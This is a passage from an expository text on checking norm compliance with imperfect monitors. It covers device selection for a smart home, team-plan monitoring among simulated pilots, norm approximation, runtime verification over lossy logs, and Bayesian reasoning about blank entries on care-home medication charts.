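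The layout of the building made a large difference to detection. In another set of large scenarios, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors and chose the number of cameras at random. With as few corridors as offices, the plain monitor detected 51% of violations and the approximate one identified 98%. With a corridor between every pair of offices, the plain monitor detected 42%, while the approximate one identified 49% and discovered another 7%. A robot with only one way out of an office has to take it, so the monitor does not need a camera there. This holds only because the simulated robots could not stand still, and the 98% would probably fall considerably if they could.

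A second group of experiments was less tied to robots. The program generated new agents, actions, obligations and prohibitions for each of 1,000 simulations, with up to 50 kinds of action and up to 500 agents, or up to 5 in the small scenarios. Actions could depend on what other agents were doing at the same time. The monitor observed each action with a fixed probability. These are the percentages of violations detected:

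| Chance of observing an action | Large: plain | Large: approximate | Small: plain | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 36 + 8 | 20 | 44 | 33 + 1 |
| 40% | 35 | 62 + 6 | 32 | 56 | 45 + 0 |
| 80% | 65 | 78 + 2 | 56 | 78 | 69 + 0 |

Here full reconstruction clearly did better than the approximate method, as one would expect when actions depend on one another. The results for fulfilments were similar.

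In the first row, violations could be detected without observing any actions because the monitor could always see when an agent did nothing. Agents did nothing only when no other action was open to them. If all of them were idle, the plain monitor could infer that nobody had performed an obligatory action. If an agent was not idle, the monitor could infer that it had taken one of the actions open to it, and these were often few because each role in the simulation allowed at most about a tenth of the actions. Criado and Such compare this to a computer network where the monitor can see which machines are sending data but not what they are sending. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents that can be idle without the monitor detecting it.

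Reconstruction helped less when there were more kinds of action. In the large scenarios with two kinds, the approximate method identified 93% of violations, compared with 53% for the plain monitor. With 128 kinds, the approximate method identified 39% and the plain monitor 31%.

The totals are approximate. For fulfilments with two kinds of action, the published figures are 95% identified and 8% discovered, which add up to 103%, so the two counts may overlap. The tables also include no count of false reports, so the case for soundness rests on the reasoning behind the algorithms, not on the simulations.

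Tests with agents that act at random do not show how well reconstruction works against agents that try to avoid detection. In the robot example, r3 is caught because it leaves a through a watched corridor. If it had gone back to e, no camera would have recorded it, and the monitor could not have ruled out that it had gone to f, which was free. A robot that knew where the cameras were could do this every time, whereas a robot moving at random eventually crosses a watched corridor. Criado and Such note that hackers can partly evade monitoring tools. Evasion reduces the number of violations the monitor detects, but it does not make its reports false. Criado's later experiments included agents that planned their actions to reach a goal, but those experiments tested a different monitor, and the agents were not trying to hide anything.

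### Reading a team's behaviour

Agents with a shared plan can be easier to interpret than agents that act at random, because a monitor that knows the plan can compare their behaviour with it. *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* (Kaminka and Tambe, 1999) used this idea to detect failures among simulated helicopter pilots. The pilots kept going wrong at critical moments despite years of development and rigorous testing.

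In one scenario, two attackers and a scout fly to a waypoint. The attackers should land there and wait while the scout flies on to look for the enemy. A pilot that fails to notice the waypoint continues with the old plan. The monitor checks whether all three are following the same plan, but it sees only their behaviour, and different plans can look alike. For example, a scout that flies forward may be scouting or may have missed the waypoint, and an attacker that has landed may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order to halt.

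Kaminka and Tambe tried two ways of resolving the ambiguity. One chooses the interpretation in which the pilots agree most and reports a failure only if they still disagree. The other chooses the one in which they disagree most. The researchers went through all eight combinations of pilots noticing or missing the waypoint. In six, the pilots followed different plans, and in the other two they all followed the same one.

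| Who monitors | Interpretation chosen | Failures detected (of 6) | False alarms (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker | most agreement | 4 | 0 |
| An attacker | most disagreement | 6 | 2 |
| The scout | most agreement | 6 | 0 |

The first method raises no false alarms, because whenever the pilots agree, at least one interpretation has them agreeing. But it misses some failures. For example, if the scout misses the waypoint and flies on while both attackers land, an attacker sees exactly what it would see if nothing had gone wrong. The second method detects every failure but also raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe prove that, without further information, no method that always makes the same choice from the same set of interpretations can be both sound (no false alarms) and complete (no missed failures).

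Together, the two methods give a monitor three possible verdicts. If the interpretation with the most agreement still contains a disagreement, the pilots disagree in every compatible interpretation, and the monitor can report a failure. If the interpretation with the most disagreement contains none, the monitor can report that the pilots agree. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", and Kaminka and Tambe suggest that the monitor should then check by communicating with the pilots. For the attacker, this would be necessary in four of the eight cases.

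As with r2, the monitor can tell that something is wrong without knowing exactly what an agent is doing. In another scenario, the scout finds the enemy and calls the attackers forward, but its message is lost. The scout sees that the attackers have not moved. They may be waiting for its signal or may have received an order to halt, but either way they are not following the plan to join it.

The scout detects all six failures in the first scenario because the attackers look different when they are flying and when they have landed. Kaminka and Tambe generalise this result. Suppose every member of a team monitors the others using the sound method, and for any two plans, at least one member's behaviour shows which of the two it is following. Then the team detects every disagreement and raises no false alarms. This does not contradict their other proof, because each member also knows which plan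 it is following itself.

That information is available only if the members share what they detect. The pilots fail by accident, through faulty sensors and lost messages, so they have every reason to report a problem, unlike a robot that enters an occupied office on purpose. The method also compares the pilots only with one another, so it detects no problem if all three miss the waypoint and fly on together.

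## Which norms can be checked, and what to watch

The owner of the smart home has to choose devices before the monitor has recorded anything, knowing only the norms and what each device would observe. Criado shows that this information is enough to sort the norms by how well the monitor will be able to judge them.

### Three classes of norm

The monitor knows some facts from sensors and infers others from recorded actions. Criado calls a fact discernible if the installed devices either sense it or record an action that has it as a precondition or postcondition, and then defines three classes:

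| Class | Target | Activation and expiry conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly detectable | controlled | the devices sense every fact in them |
| Partially detectable | controlled | every fact in them is discernible, but the devices do not sense all of them |
| Non-detectable | not controlled, or | some fact in them is not discernible |

The conditions "always" and "never" need no device. In the smart home, the classes depend on what the owner buys:

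| Devices | n1 and n2 (thermostat) | n3 (window) |
|---|---|---|
| r2 | non-detectable | non-detectable |
| r1 | perfectly detectable | non-detectable |
| r1 and r2 | perfectly detectable | perfectly detectable |
| button recorder and r2 | perfectly detectable | partially detectable |

The button recorder is the cheaper substitute for r1 described earlier, which records every button press but senses nothing.

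Partially detectable norms can differ greatly in how well a monitor can check them. If the buttons always work and are the only way to switch the air conditioner on or off, the monitor can always infer whether it is on and can judge n3 as well as it could with r1. If the air conditioner also has a remote control that the recorder misses, the monitor can infer that it is on just after somebody presses the button, but a step later somebody may have turned it off unseen. The monitor can then judge a window opened just after the press, but not one opened an hour later. Criado's definition classes n3 as partially detectable in both cases.

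A monitor may still detect violations of a norm in the lowest class. Suppose the owner has r1 and a contact on the window frame, which senses whether the window is open but does not record anyone opening it. No device controls *open*, so n3 counts as non-detectable. But if the contact reads "shut" at one step and "open" at the next, somebody must have opened the window, and the all-histories test can report the violation. Criado's classes do not account for this kind of evidence, which reconstruction relies on.

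### Violations that come to light later

Engineers who study faults in machines and networks use a test that does include such traces. They model the machine as a discrete-event system, which moves from state to state through separate events, only some of which the monitor observes. Sampath and colleagues defined in 1995 what it means for a fault in such a system to be diagnosable. There must be a number N for which the following is true:

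If a history continues for at least N steps after the fault, then every history that looks the same to the monitor also contains the fault.

Suppose the care home keeps a spare packet of 14 tablets in a cupboard. Nobody may open the packet, and the manager counts the tablets at the end of every shift. The monitor sees the counts but not the cupboard.

| Branch | Unseen event | What the monitor sees later |
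|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | a count of 14 |
| Faulty | a worker takes a tablet | a count of 13 |

Taking a tablet is diagnosable here, with N equal to the largest number of steps in a shift. If workers can put a tablet back before the count, the taking is no longer diagnosable, because one faulty history now ends in a count of 14, as the normal branch does. This holds even if most workers would forget to put it back, since the definition covers every continuation. Taking a tablet is also not diagnosable if the manager can postpone the count indefinitely, because no fixed N would be large enough, even though the first count would still reveal the loss.

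If a fault is known to be diagnosable within N steps and the monitor has not detected it, the fault cannot have happened N or more steps ago. The monitor can therefore conclude that people neglected a duty or obeyed a prohibition even when the action leaves its trace late, provided that it waits N steps after the norm expires. For a controlled action, N is zero, because the record appears as soon as somebody performs the action.

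To test for diagnosability, a designer needs a model of everything the system can do, and a home described by 30 yes-or-no facts may have over a billion states. The designer can apply Criado's classes just by comparing each norm with the list of devices.

### Combining monitors

If one monitor cannot check a norm, two monitors together may be able to. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent a monitor m by the set of histories m(h) that it considers possible when the true history is h. A combined monitor considers a history possible only if both of its members do:

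(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(h) = m₁(h) ∩ m₂(h)

In one of their examples, adapted to the care home, a norm requires exactly one of two workers, Anna and Ben, to be on the ward. One monitor sees only whether Anna is there, and the other only whether Ben is.

| Who is on the ward | Norm | Possible, given the view of Anna | Possible, given the view of Ben | Possible, given both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | violated | both, or Anna alone | both, or Ben alone | both |
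| Anna alone | obeyed | both, or Anna alone | Anna alone, or nobody | Anna alone |
| Ben alone | obeyed | Ben alone, or nobody | both, or Ben alone | Ben alone |
| Nobody | violated | Ben alone, or nobody | Anna alone, or nobody | nobody |

The two monitors together can always give a verdict, but neither can ever do so alone, because each pair of possibilities contains one violation and one case of compliance.

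The monitors have to share what they observed. If they shared only their verdicts, each would report "unknown" every time, which would give the other no information. Bulling and colleagues point out that a single signal for "both are present" would not be enough either. When that signal is off, there may be one worker on the ward, as the norm requires, or none, which violates it.

If neither monitor rules out the true history, the combined monitor won't either, and it will be at least as precise as either one. But combining monitors makes an inaccurate sensor more dangerous. Suppose Anna is on the ward alone and Ben's sensor wrongly shows him as present. Each monitor would return "unknown" by itself, but the combined monitor reports a violation that did not happen.

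More monitors also cost more to buy and connect. Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, in *A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification*, describe a network of local monitors that each see part of a system and share information. Their *Security and Robustness Issues in Collaborative Runtime Verification* considers attackers who disable part of such a network or extract sensitive information from it. In a home, the combined record would reveal more about the household than either device alone.

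### Weakening the norm

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) changes the norm to suit the monitor instead of adding devices. In its main example, cars may not exceed 60 miles per hour on a stretch of road. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. It cannot check the norm, because a car at 60 looks the same as one at 70. The method replaces the norm with one that forbids driving at 80. The camera can detect every violation of the new norm, and because everyone who violates it also violates the old one, the camera flags nobody wrongly. It does miss drivers who go at 70.

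An approximation in this sense must use only facts that the monitor can observe, and every violation of it must also violate the original norm. The best approximation misses the fewest violations of that norm. To find it, the designer replaces each part of the norm with an inner or outer version. The inner version is true only when the monitor's observations prove the original part true, while the outer version is true whenever they don't rule it out.

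| Part of the norm | For an obligation | For a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The condition that activates it | inner | inner |
| What it obliges or forbids | outer | inner |
| The deadline | inner | outer |

Each replacement makes the norm harder to violate. An obligation becomes overdue only when its deadline has certainly passed, while a prohibition lapses as soon as its deadline may have passed. If the original norm obliges drivers to go at 60, the approximation obliges them to go at 60 or 70. (The published example gives the class for 80 at this point, but the definition implies 60 or 70.)

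Alechina and colleagues require an approximation to work in every system that obeys the known rules, not just the current one. If all the speeding cars on a road were red, a monitor could detect all the speeding by enforcing a ban on red cars, but it would wrongly flag a driver as soon as someone drove a red car within the speed limit.

The calculation can be slow. Twenty yes-or-no observations have over a million possible combinations of answers. Alechina and colleagues argue that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, the problem is exponentially hard in the worst case. But the designer has to do the calculation only once, before the monitor starts.

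The best approximation may also be useless. With only r2 in the smart home, there may never be an observation that proves the air conditioner is on, in which case the approximation of n3 would never apply. A ban on opening the window at any time would be easy to check with r2, but it is not an approximation in the required sense because it would punish people for opening the window when n3 allows it.

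Weakening a norm allows a monitor to give a definite verdict on the weaker norm every time, and everyone can know in advance what the monitor will enforce. It does not help the monitor detect more violations than it could by applying the all-histories test to the original norm, because any camera footage that proves a driver violated the weaker norm also proves a violation of the original.

### When nobody may rewrite the norm

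Criado objects that designers often cannot change the norms they have to monitor, such as laws and contracts. For example, a court would not accept that a contract requires less because one party has limited means of monitoring it.

Alechina and colleagues could reply that the law can stay as it is while the approximation describes how the authorities enforce it. The legal limit would remain 60, and the police would set the camera to fine drivers who exceed 70. Two uses they give for approximations fit this reply. Agents deciding whether to comply need to know which norms are actually in force, and designers need to know whether the enforceable norm is close enough to the ideal one.

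This answers the objection about changing the law, but the gap between the law and its enforcement still matters. A driver who knows the camera's threshold can drive at 70 without risking a penalty. The authorities must also not treat compliance with the weaker norm as compliance with the law. To reward lawful drivers, they would need a norm stricter than the law, so that anyone who fulfilled it had certainly obeyed the law. This camera could not be used for that, because none of its readings proves that a car was going at 60.

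Another approach is to keep the norms unchanged and determine which of them a monitor can check despite missing entries. In *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017) present an algorithm that determines in advance whether a monitor can soundly check a formula when a log loses some events for a time and, if so, builds the monitor. They also define monotonicity, the property that a verdict stays the same even if someone later recovers the lost events. They tested the method on common formula types and on logs from Google's computer clusters and a video player.

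Whether an incomplete log can prove a violation depends on the form of the norm. If nobody may unlock a medicines cupboard at night, an accurate record of someone doing so proves a violation, whatever else is missing from the log. But if workers must lock the cupboard before anyone unlocks it again, two "unlock" entries in a row don't prove a violation, because a "lock" entry may be missing between them.

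In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite a given kind of change to the record. They prove that a verdict that is trustworthy after one such change is trustworthy after any number of them, so a designer does not have to test every combination of missing entries.

Designers sometimes leave events unrecorded on purpose, because recording everything slows a program down. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) describes how to construct a monitor that produces no false positives when events are missing, whether they were skipped deliberately or lost by accident.

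### Buying devices within a budget

Most owners cannot buy every device, so they need a way to compare the sets they can afford. Criado measures how much of each norm a set of devices covers:

coverage of a norm = (parts of the norm that the devices cover) / (all parts of the norm)

A norm's parts are its target and each fact in its activation and expiry conditions, not counting "always" and "never". The devices cover a target if they control it, and a fact if it is discernible. Norms n1 and n2 have one part each. Norm n3 has three: opening the window, the air conditioner being on, and the air conditioner being off.

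| Devices | Cost | n1 | n2 | n3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| r2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| r1 and r2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 | 3 |

With a budget of 5, the owner should buy r1. In the series of actions traced earlier, r2 led to no verdicts. With r1, the monitor detects that somebody raised the temperature, though it still misses the window. Criado also lets owners weight norms by importance, but no weighting would make r2 the better choice here, because r1 covers more of every norm.

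Comparing every set becomes impractical because 30 devices can form over a billion sets. When the devices do not overlap, their values add up, and choosing a set is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A greedy method, which repeatedly buys the device that looks best at the moment, does fairly well because coverage has diminishing returns. A device adds only those parts of norms that the owner's other devices do not already cover. For example, a second thermostat recorder would add nothing to r1. In symbols, if A ⊆ B and the device s is not in B, then

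v(A ∪ {s}) − v(A) ≥ v(B ∪ {s}) − v(B)

Mathematicians call such a function submodular. Devices that look worthless individually therefore can't be very valuable together. Suppose every device costs the same and the owner can afford k of them. Buying the whole best set would close the gap between the owner's current value and the best possible one, so at least one device in that set would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy method always buys a device at least that good, so after k purchases at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. The method therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

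Different prices make the problem harder. Criado uses an algorithm called CELF, which makes two greedy lists and keeps the better one. One list ranks devices by value and ignores their prices, while the other ranks them by value for money. Each can go badly wrong by itself:

- Ranking by value may spend the whole budget on one expensive device when five cheap ones would together have covered far more.
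- Ranking by value for money may buy a cheap device and leave too little for a better one. If r2 cost 0.5, it would offer more value per unit of cost than r1. The owner would buy it first and could no longer afford r1.

CELF guarantees at least ½(1 − 1/e) of the best possible value, or about 32%, and usually does much better. (The published pseudocode has "argmin" where the text describes choosing the highest value. A program that followed it exactly would buy r2.)

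### Coverage without a verdict

The guarantee applies to coverage, which can be high even when the monitor cannot give any verdicts. In the table above, r1 has a coverage of 2/3 for n3, although a monitor with r1 alone cannot give any verdicts on n3.

This can lead to a bad purchase. Suppose a home has three norms. Nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is on, nobody may open the balcony door while it is on, and nobody may ever use the oven. The owner can afford either a meter that senses whether the air conditioner is on or a device that records every use of the oven. The meter has a value of 4/3, because it covers two of the three parts of each air-conditioning norm, while the oven recorder has a value of 1. An owner who follows the method buys the meter, which cannot support a verdict on any of the norms, instead of the recorder, which would detect every violation of the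 oven norm.

Counting only the norms the monitor can judge would prevent this mistake, but it would also remove the diminishing returns. In the smart home, r2 alone makes no norm checkable, but adding it to r1 makes n3 checkable. A greedy method that considers one device at a time can miss such pairs.

Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, avoid this problem by choosing norms instead of single monitors. Their program lists the sets of monitors sufficient for each norm, then repeatedly selects the norm with the highest penalty per unit of extra cost. The extra cost excludes monitors it has already bought. In the smart home with a budget of 6, it would buy r1 for the thermostat norms and then add n3 for 1 more.

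Krzisch and colleagues tested this method in eight planning domains, including one where agents driving between cities must not drive drunk. It handled almost 300 norms in under a second. On problems small enough to solve exactly, it came closer to the best solution than a simpler method that ranked monitors by how many norms each could partly detect. But the method has no guarantee like CELF's, and the experiments assumed the monitors could always check the state after an action, which made detection easier.

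### How the choices performed in simulations

Criado tested the coverage method in randomly generated environments where agents also acted at random. The large scenarios had 10 to 50 devices and 100 agents, and each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs. For comparison, another monitor simply bought the cheapest devices until the money ran out, which gave it as many devices as possible. The table shows the average percentage of norms that were perfectly and partially detectable in the large scenarios:

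| Budget, as a share of the cost of all devices | Perfectly detectable: chosen by coverage | Perfectly detectable: as many devices as possible | Partially detectable: chosen by coverage | Partially detectable: as many devices as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 26 | 14 | 13 |
| 40% | 52 | 50 | 19 | 16 |
| 60% | 67 | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| 80% | 79 | 78 | 15 | 13 |

During the runs, the monitor that chose devices by coverage detected on average 7 to 16% more violations and fulfilments than the other monitor. Choosing by coverage matters less as the budget grows, because both monitors end up with most of the devices.

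In small scenarios, with 5 to 10 devices and 5 agents, Criado could also try every set of devices within the budget and keep the one that detected the most. The coverage method detected 89% as many violations and fulfilments as this optimum when the budget varied, and 83 to 89% across all the experiments. The optimum is a demanding benchmark because it depended on what the agents did in each run, which no buyer could know in advance.

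The number of detectable norms is also a poor guide to how much a monitor will detect. In the small scenarios, with enough money for every device, the coverage method made 91% of norms perfectly detectable, while the optimal sets made only 63% so. The optimal sets still detected everything that happened, because many norms never became relevant and agents never performed some of the actions.

### Why switching devices did worse

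The third competitor chose its devices again at each step, using the method from *Selective Norm Monitoring* to predict what agents would do next and observe the most promising actions. In the random environments it did about as well as the coverage method. When the budget varied, the coverage method detected 1 to 4% less, which was not a statistically significant difference, and took 71 to 94% less time.

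The results differed in four benchmark domains also used to test plan recognition: stacking blocks into words, moving around a grid, breaking into computers, and delivering goods. Here a single agent planned its actions to reach a goal, while the norms and devices were still random. The coverage method detected 17 to 114% more violations than the switching monitor, and 7 to 12% more than the monitor with as many devices as possible.

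Criado attributes the switching monitor's poor results partly to bad predictions. In every domain except computer intrusion, almost any action was possible at any time, so the monitor could not predict which one to watch for. The same problem arose in the random environments as the number of actions increased. The monitor's coverage was also not continuous, as described earlier, which limited the verdicts it could reach.

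The exact percentages may not apply to real homes, because the simulations assigned actions to devices at random. A real thermostat records a group of related actions, which often appear in the same norms. Also, few owners could switch devices at each step, because they have to install them first.

Switching makes more sense for a guard or a camera that can turn, especially if the aim is to catch breaches of prohibitions, since one sighting is enough to establish a violation. Criado and Such found that choosing which agents to watch significantly increased the number of violations detected. To sanction neglected duties, the monitor should keep watching the same actions until the norm expires.

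## Unreliable records and probable violations

Under Criado's rules, a missing entry yields "unknown" unless the devices record every execution of the target. The result is the same whether the devices miss one execution in two or one in ten thousand. But if staff almost always sign the chart, a manager has good reason to worry about a blank box, even though it doesn't prove that the resident missed her tablet.

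If a worker who gave the tablet would probably have signed for it, a blank box makes it more likely that nobody gave it. How much more likely depends on the capture rate, the probability that the record contains an action, given that somebody performed it.

### How much a blank box shows

Suppose that care workers miss 5% of doses and, for now, that they never sign for a dose they did not give. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the resident missed her dose if the box is blank:

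P(missed | blank) = P(blank | missed) × P(missed) / P(blank)

A missed dose always leaves a blank, so P(blank | missed) is 1. A dose that a worker gave leaves a blank with probability 1 − c, where c is the capture rate. If p is the proportion of doses that workers miss, then

P(missed | blank) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

For example, workers miss 50 of 1,000 doses and give the other 950. At a capture rate of 0.9, they sign for 855 of the doses they gave and leave 95 blank. The chart then has 145 blank boxes, of which 50, or 34.5%, are for missed doses.

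| Capture rate | Probability that the resident missed the dose, if the box is blank | Effect of the blank on the odds of a missed dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | none |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 2 times higher |
| 0.9 | 34.5% | 10 times higher |
| 0.99 | 84.0% | 100 times higher |
| 1 | 100% | certainty |

A blank box is evidence of a missed dose if a blank is more likely when the dose was missed than when it was given. Without false entries, this is true whenever the capture rate is above 0, meaning that workers sign for at least some of the doses they give. An incomplete record can therefore still provide evidence of a violation, but that evidence may fall well short of proof. At a capture rate of 0.99, a manager who reprimanded someone for every blank would be wrong about one time in six.

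A missing entry can also be very weak evidence. On the Italian surgical wards described earlier, the records included 40% of the activities that observers saw. At that capture rate, a missing entry would raise the probability of a missed activity from 5% to only 8%.

The probability that a blank reflects a violation also depends on how often people break the norm. At a capture rate of 0.99, 9% of blanks are missed doses if workers miss one dose in a thousand, and 99% are if workers miss half.

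For a prohibition, a missing entry is evidence of compliance. If people break the prohibition 5% of the time and a device records 90% of violations, the probability of a violation falls to 0.5% when the log has no entry.

### Missing fossils

Philosophers of science have debated the same inference using fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, animals intermediate between them may once have existed. The debate is about whether failing to find a fossil of such an animal counts against a common ancestor or shows only that the fossil record is poor.

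One answer relies on the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. If finding an intermediate fossil would support common ancestry, failing to find one must count against it, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose the chance of having found one by now is one in a thousand if the species share an ancestor, and zero if they do not. Failing to find one then lowers the odds of a common ancestor by only 0.1 per cent.

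In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when researchers would strongly expect to find it. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such strong expectations, but they often argue from missing evidence. Brewer thinks these arguments are justified because they prompt researchers to investigate related hypotheses, such as why the evidence might be missing.

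The objection does not affect the care home calculation, which requires only that a blank be more likely after a missed dose than after one that was given. This can be true even if workers often fail to sign for doses they give. Brewer's proposal is still good advice for the manager. Even a weak suspicion gives her a reason to check whether the chart was in the room that morning or whether a temporary worker was on shift.

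### Measuring the capture rate

A manager can estimate the capture rate by having observers watch workers give doses and then check the chart. This test cannot show that the rate is exactly 1. If observers watch 300 doses and find a signature for each, the true rate might still be 0.99, which would produce 300 signatures in a row about one time in twenty. At that rate, a blank would mean a missed dose only 84% of the time.

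If she knows the capture rate, she can estimate how many doses workers missed without identifying any of them. In the example, the chart has 855 signatures. At a capture rate of 0.9, workers must have given about 855 / 0.9 = 950 doses, so they missed about 50 of the 1,000, which is the 5% that the formula needs. A small error in the capture rate changes the estimate considerably. It would be 28 missed doses at a rate of 0.88 and 71 at 0.92.

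### When people sign for things they did not do

False entries make blank boxes weaker evidence of missed doses. If workers sign for a fraction f of the doses they miss, a blank multiplies the odds of a missed dose by

(1 − f) / (1 − c)

If f equals c, a blank is not evidence either way about whether the resident received her tablet. If workers sign for missed doses more often than for doses they gave, a blank is evidence that she received it.

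In the hospital drug rounds described earlier, patients missed 16 doses, leaving aside any that nurses openly recorded as not given. Nurses had signed for 14 of the 16, so only two of the four blank boxes meant a missed dose. If they had left all 16 boxes blank, 16 of the 18 blanks (89%) would have meant a missed dose. The numbers are small, but they show that a high capture rate is not enough to make a blank box strong evidence of a missed dose.

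### When people want the record to disappear

The calculations above assume that the chance of an entry being missing may depend on the action, but not otherwise on whether someone broke the norm. People who break a norm may interfere with the record, in which case a missing entry is evidence of a violation.

Suppose that opening the medicines cupboard at night is forbidden, but somebody does it on 5% of nights. The recorder is off on 20% of those nights, because some offenders unplug it, and fails by accident on 1% of the other nights. Over 1,000 nights, the log is missing on about 10 nights with a violation and 9.5 nights without one. A missing log therefore raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 51%. The manager still cannot prove a violation on any of those nights, but she has much more reason to investigate them than nights with a complete log.

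Offenders may instead use a route that the recorder does not cover. If tests with cooperative staff suggest a capture rate of 90%, a night without an entry appears to carry a 0.5% risk of a violation. But if real offenders know the unmonitored route and the recorder captures only 20% of them, the risk is 4%, which is only slightly lower than before the log was checked.

Two records may also fail together. If the care home has two logs that each miss 10% of doses independently, both miss the same dose only 1% of the time, and two blanks raise the probability of a violation to the 84% in the table. If every gap is caused by a power cut that stops both logs, the second blank adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 34.5%.

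### Estimating what happened in a gap

Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, discuss how a statistical model of a program's behaviour can fill the gaps that engineers leave in a log to save time. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, introduced a method that calculates the probability that a run with gaps satisfies a norm:

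1. The engineers learn a hidden Markov model from complete records of earlier runs. In such a model, the program moves between states that nobody observes. Each state has fixed probabilities for which state comes next and which event the program produces.
2. They write the norm as a checker, a small machine that reads events in order and finishes in an "accepting" state if the run satisfied the norm.
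3. The monitor tracks the probability of every combination of a program state and a checker state.
4. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the checker is accepting, as a share of the total.

Let αₜ(i, m) be the weight of program state i and checker state m after t events. When the monitor records another event e, it calculates

αₜ₊₁(j, n) = Σ αₜ(i, m) × A(i, j) × b(j, e)

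Here A(i, j) is the probability that the program moves from i to j, and b(j, e) is the probability that it produces e in state j. The sum covers every program state i and every checker state m from which e takes the checker to n. At a gap, the monitor computes this sum for every event that might have occurred and adds the results. If the number of events in the gap is unknown, the monitor also weights each possible length by its probability.

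In an example from Stoller and colleagues, every command to a Mars rover's instrument must lead to a report of success, with no report of failure before it. Suppose the log contains a command and its dispatch to the instrument, then ends with one missing event. In their illustrative model, the missing event is a report from the instrument with a probability of 0.93, and 97% of reports are successes. The command therefore succeeded with a probability of 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. A monitor that ignored the gap would find no report of success and flag a violation.

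The method was tested on 200 simulated records, each with 200 commands. About half the records satisfied the norm. The model was learned from half of the records and tested on the rest, after 47% of the events were replaced with gaps. To measure accuracy, the records were grouped by calculated probability, and each group's average probability was compared with the share of its records that satisfied the norm. The two differed by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 31 when the monitor ignored the gaps.

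That result is impressive given that almost half the events were missing, but the test was favourable in several ways. The same simulator produced the training and test records, and the researchers used the original records to match each missing event to its command. Probabilities also score well on their measure if they are right on average, even if they are uninformative. If half the records satisfied the norm, a monitor that gave "50%" every time would get a nearly perfect score.

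Stoller and colleagues also mention that a monitor can select a few objects in a program and record every relevant event for those and nothing for the others. This avoids gaps in the records it does keep. In the care home, this would mean watching three residents continuously instead of all of them some of the time. The manager would get definite verdicts on those three and none on the rest.

A monitor can also use probabilities to decide where to look. In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues estimate how likely each monitored item is to break a norm soon and use the estimates to decide where to switch monitoring on. This resembles the switching monitor in the previous section.

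### Two objections to probable verdicts

Criado objects that Stoller and colleagues' method needs training data, which designers often do not have, and that its results are not sound. The results are also not monotonic, because the probability may change if someone later recovers a missing event.

The first objection is serious because a new system has no earlier runs to learn from, and even an old one may lack complete records of its runs. The care home would need observers on the ward to collect such records, and workers may sign more carefully while someone is watching. *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (2025) investigates how to learn monitors for machines whose state is only partly known and whose environment may lack a precise model, but it reports only initial results.

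The second objection matters only if someone treats a probability as proof of a violation. "The resident probably missed her dose" can be a correct assessment of the evidence even if she received it. If the manager calculates 34.5% at noon and a worker signs the chart at two, the probability should fall to zero, assuming there are no false entries. This revision is not a flaw in the method, but it is a problem if the manager has already punished someone based on the first figure. The threshold for sanctions has to account for that possibility.

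When the capture rate is below 1, the sound answer for every blank box is "unknown", which gives a manager with 145 blanks no reason to check one before another. Probabilities can help her choose. Suppose workers miss 5% of both vitamin tablets and morphine doses, and sign for half the vitamins they give but 99% of the morphine. A blank then means a missed dose 84% of the time for morphine and 9.5% of the time for vitamins. She should ask about the morphine first, even apart from the greater harm of missing it.

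### Which verdicts survive a faulty record

A faulty log may be missing records or contain false ones. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) gives an example of how each can happen. A developer may label an important message as minor, so that a filter discards it. A program may also use the message "Error reading resource" for both disk and network failures, so that a monitor looking for disk failures counts a network failure as one.

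The two faults affect different verdict rules:

| Verdict | If the log may lose records of the target | If the log may contain false records of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation fulfilled | sound | may be false |
| Prohibition violated | sound | may be false |
| Obligation violated | may be false | sound |
| Prohibition fulfilled | may be false | sound |

The first two verdicts are sound if every entry is true, and the other two are sound if every execution leaves an entry. A false signature can prevent the monitor from reporting a missed dose, but it cannot make the monitor report a dose as missed when the resident received it. If a log has both false and missing entries, as a handwritten chart usually does, none of the four rules is sound.

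People who want to hide their own violations delete records of forbidden actions or invent records of obligatory ones. The table implies that neither trick makes the monitor report a violation that did not happen, although both can make it miss violations and report false fulfilments. False reports of violations come from accidents or from people who want somebody else punished.

The table covers only records of the target. Faulty records of other actions can lead to errors about whether a norm is relevant, which can affect any verdict. If the smart home's button recorder misses someone turning off the air conditioner, the monitor makes the same mistake as in the power cut described earlier and falsely reports a violation of n3 when someone opens the window.

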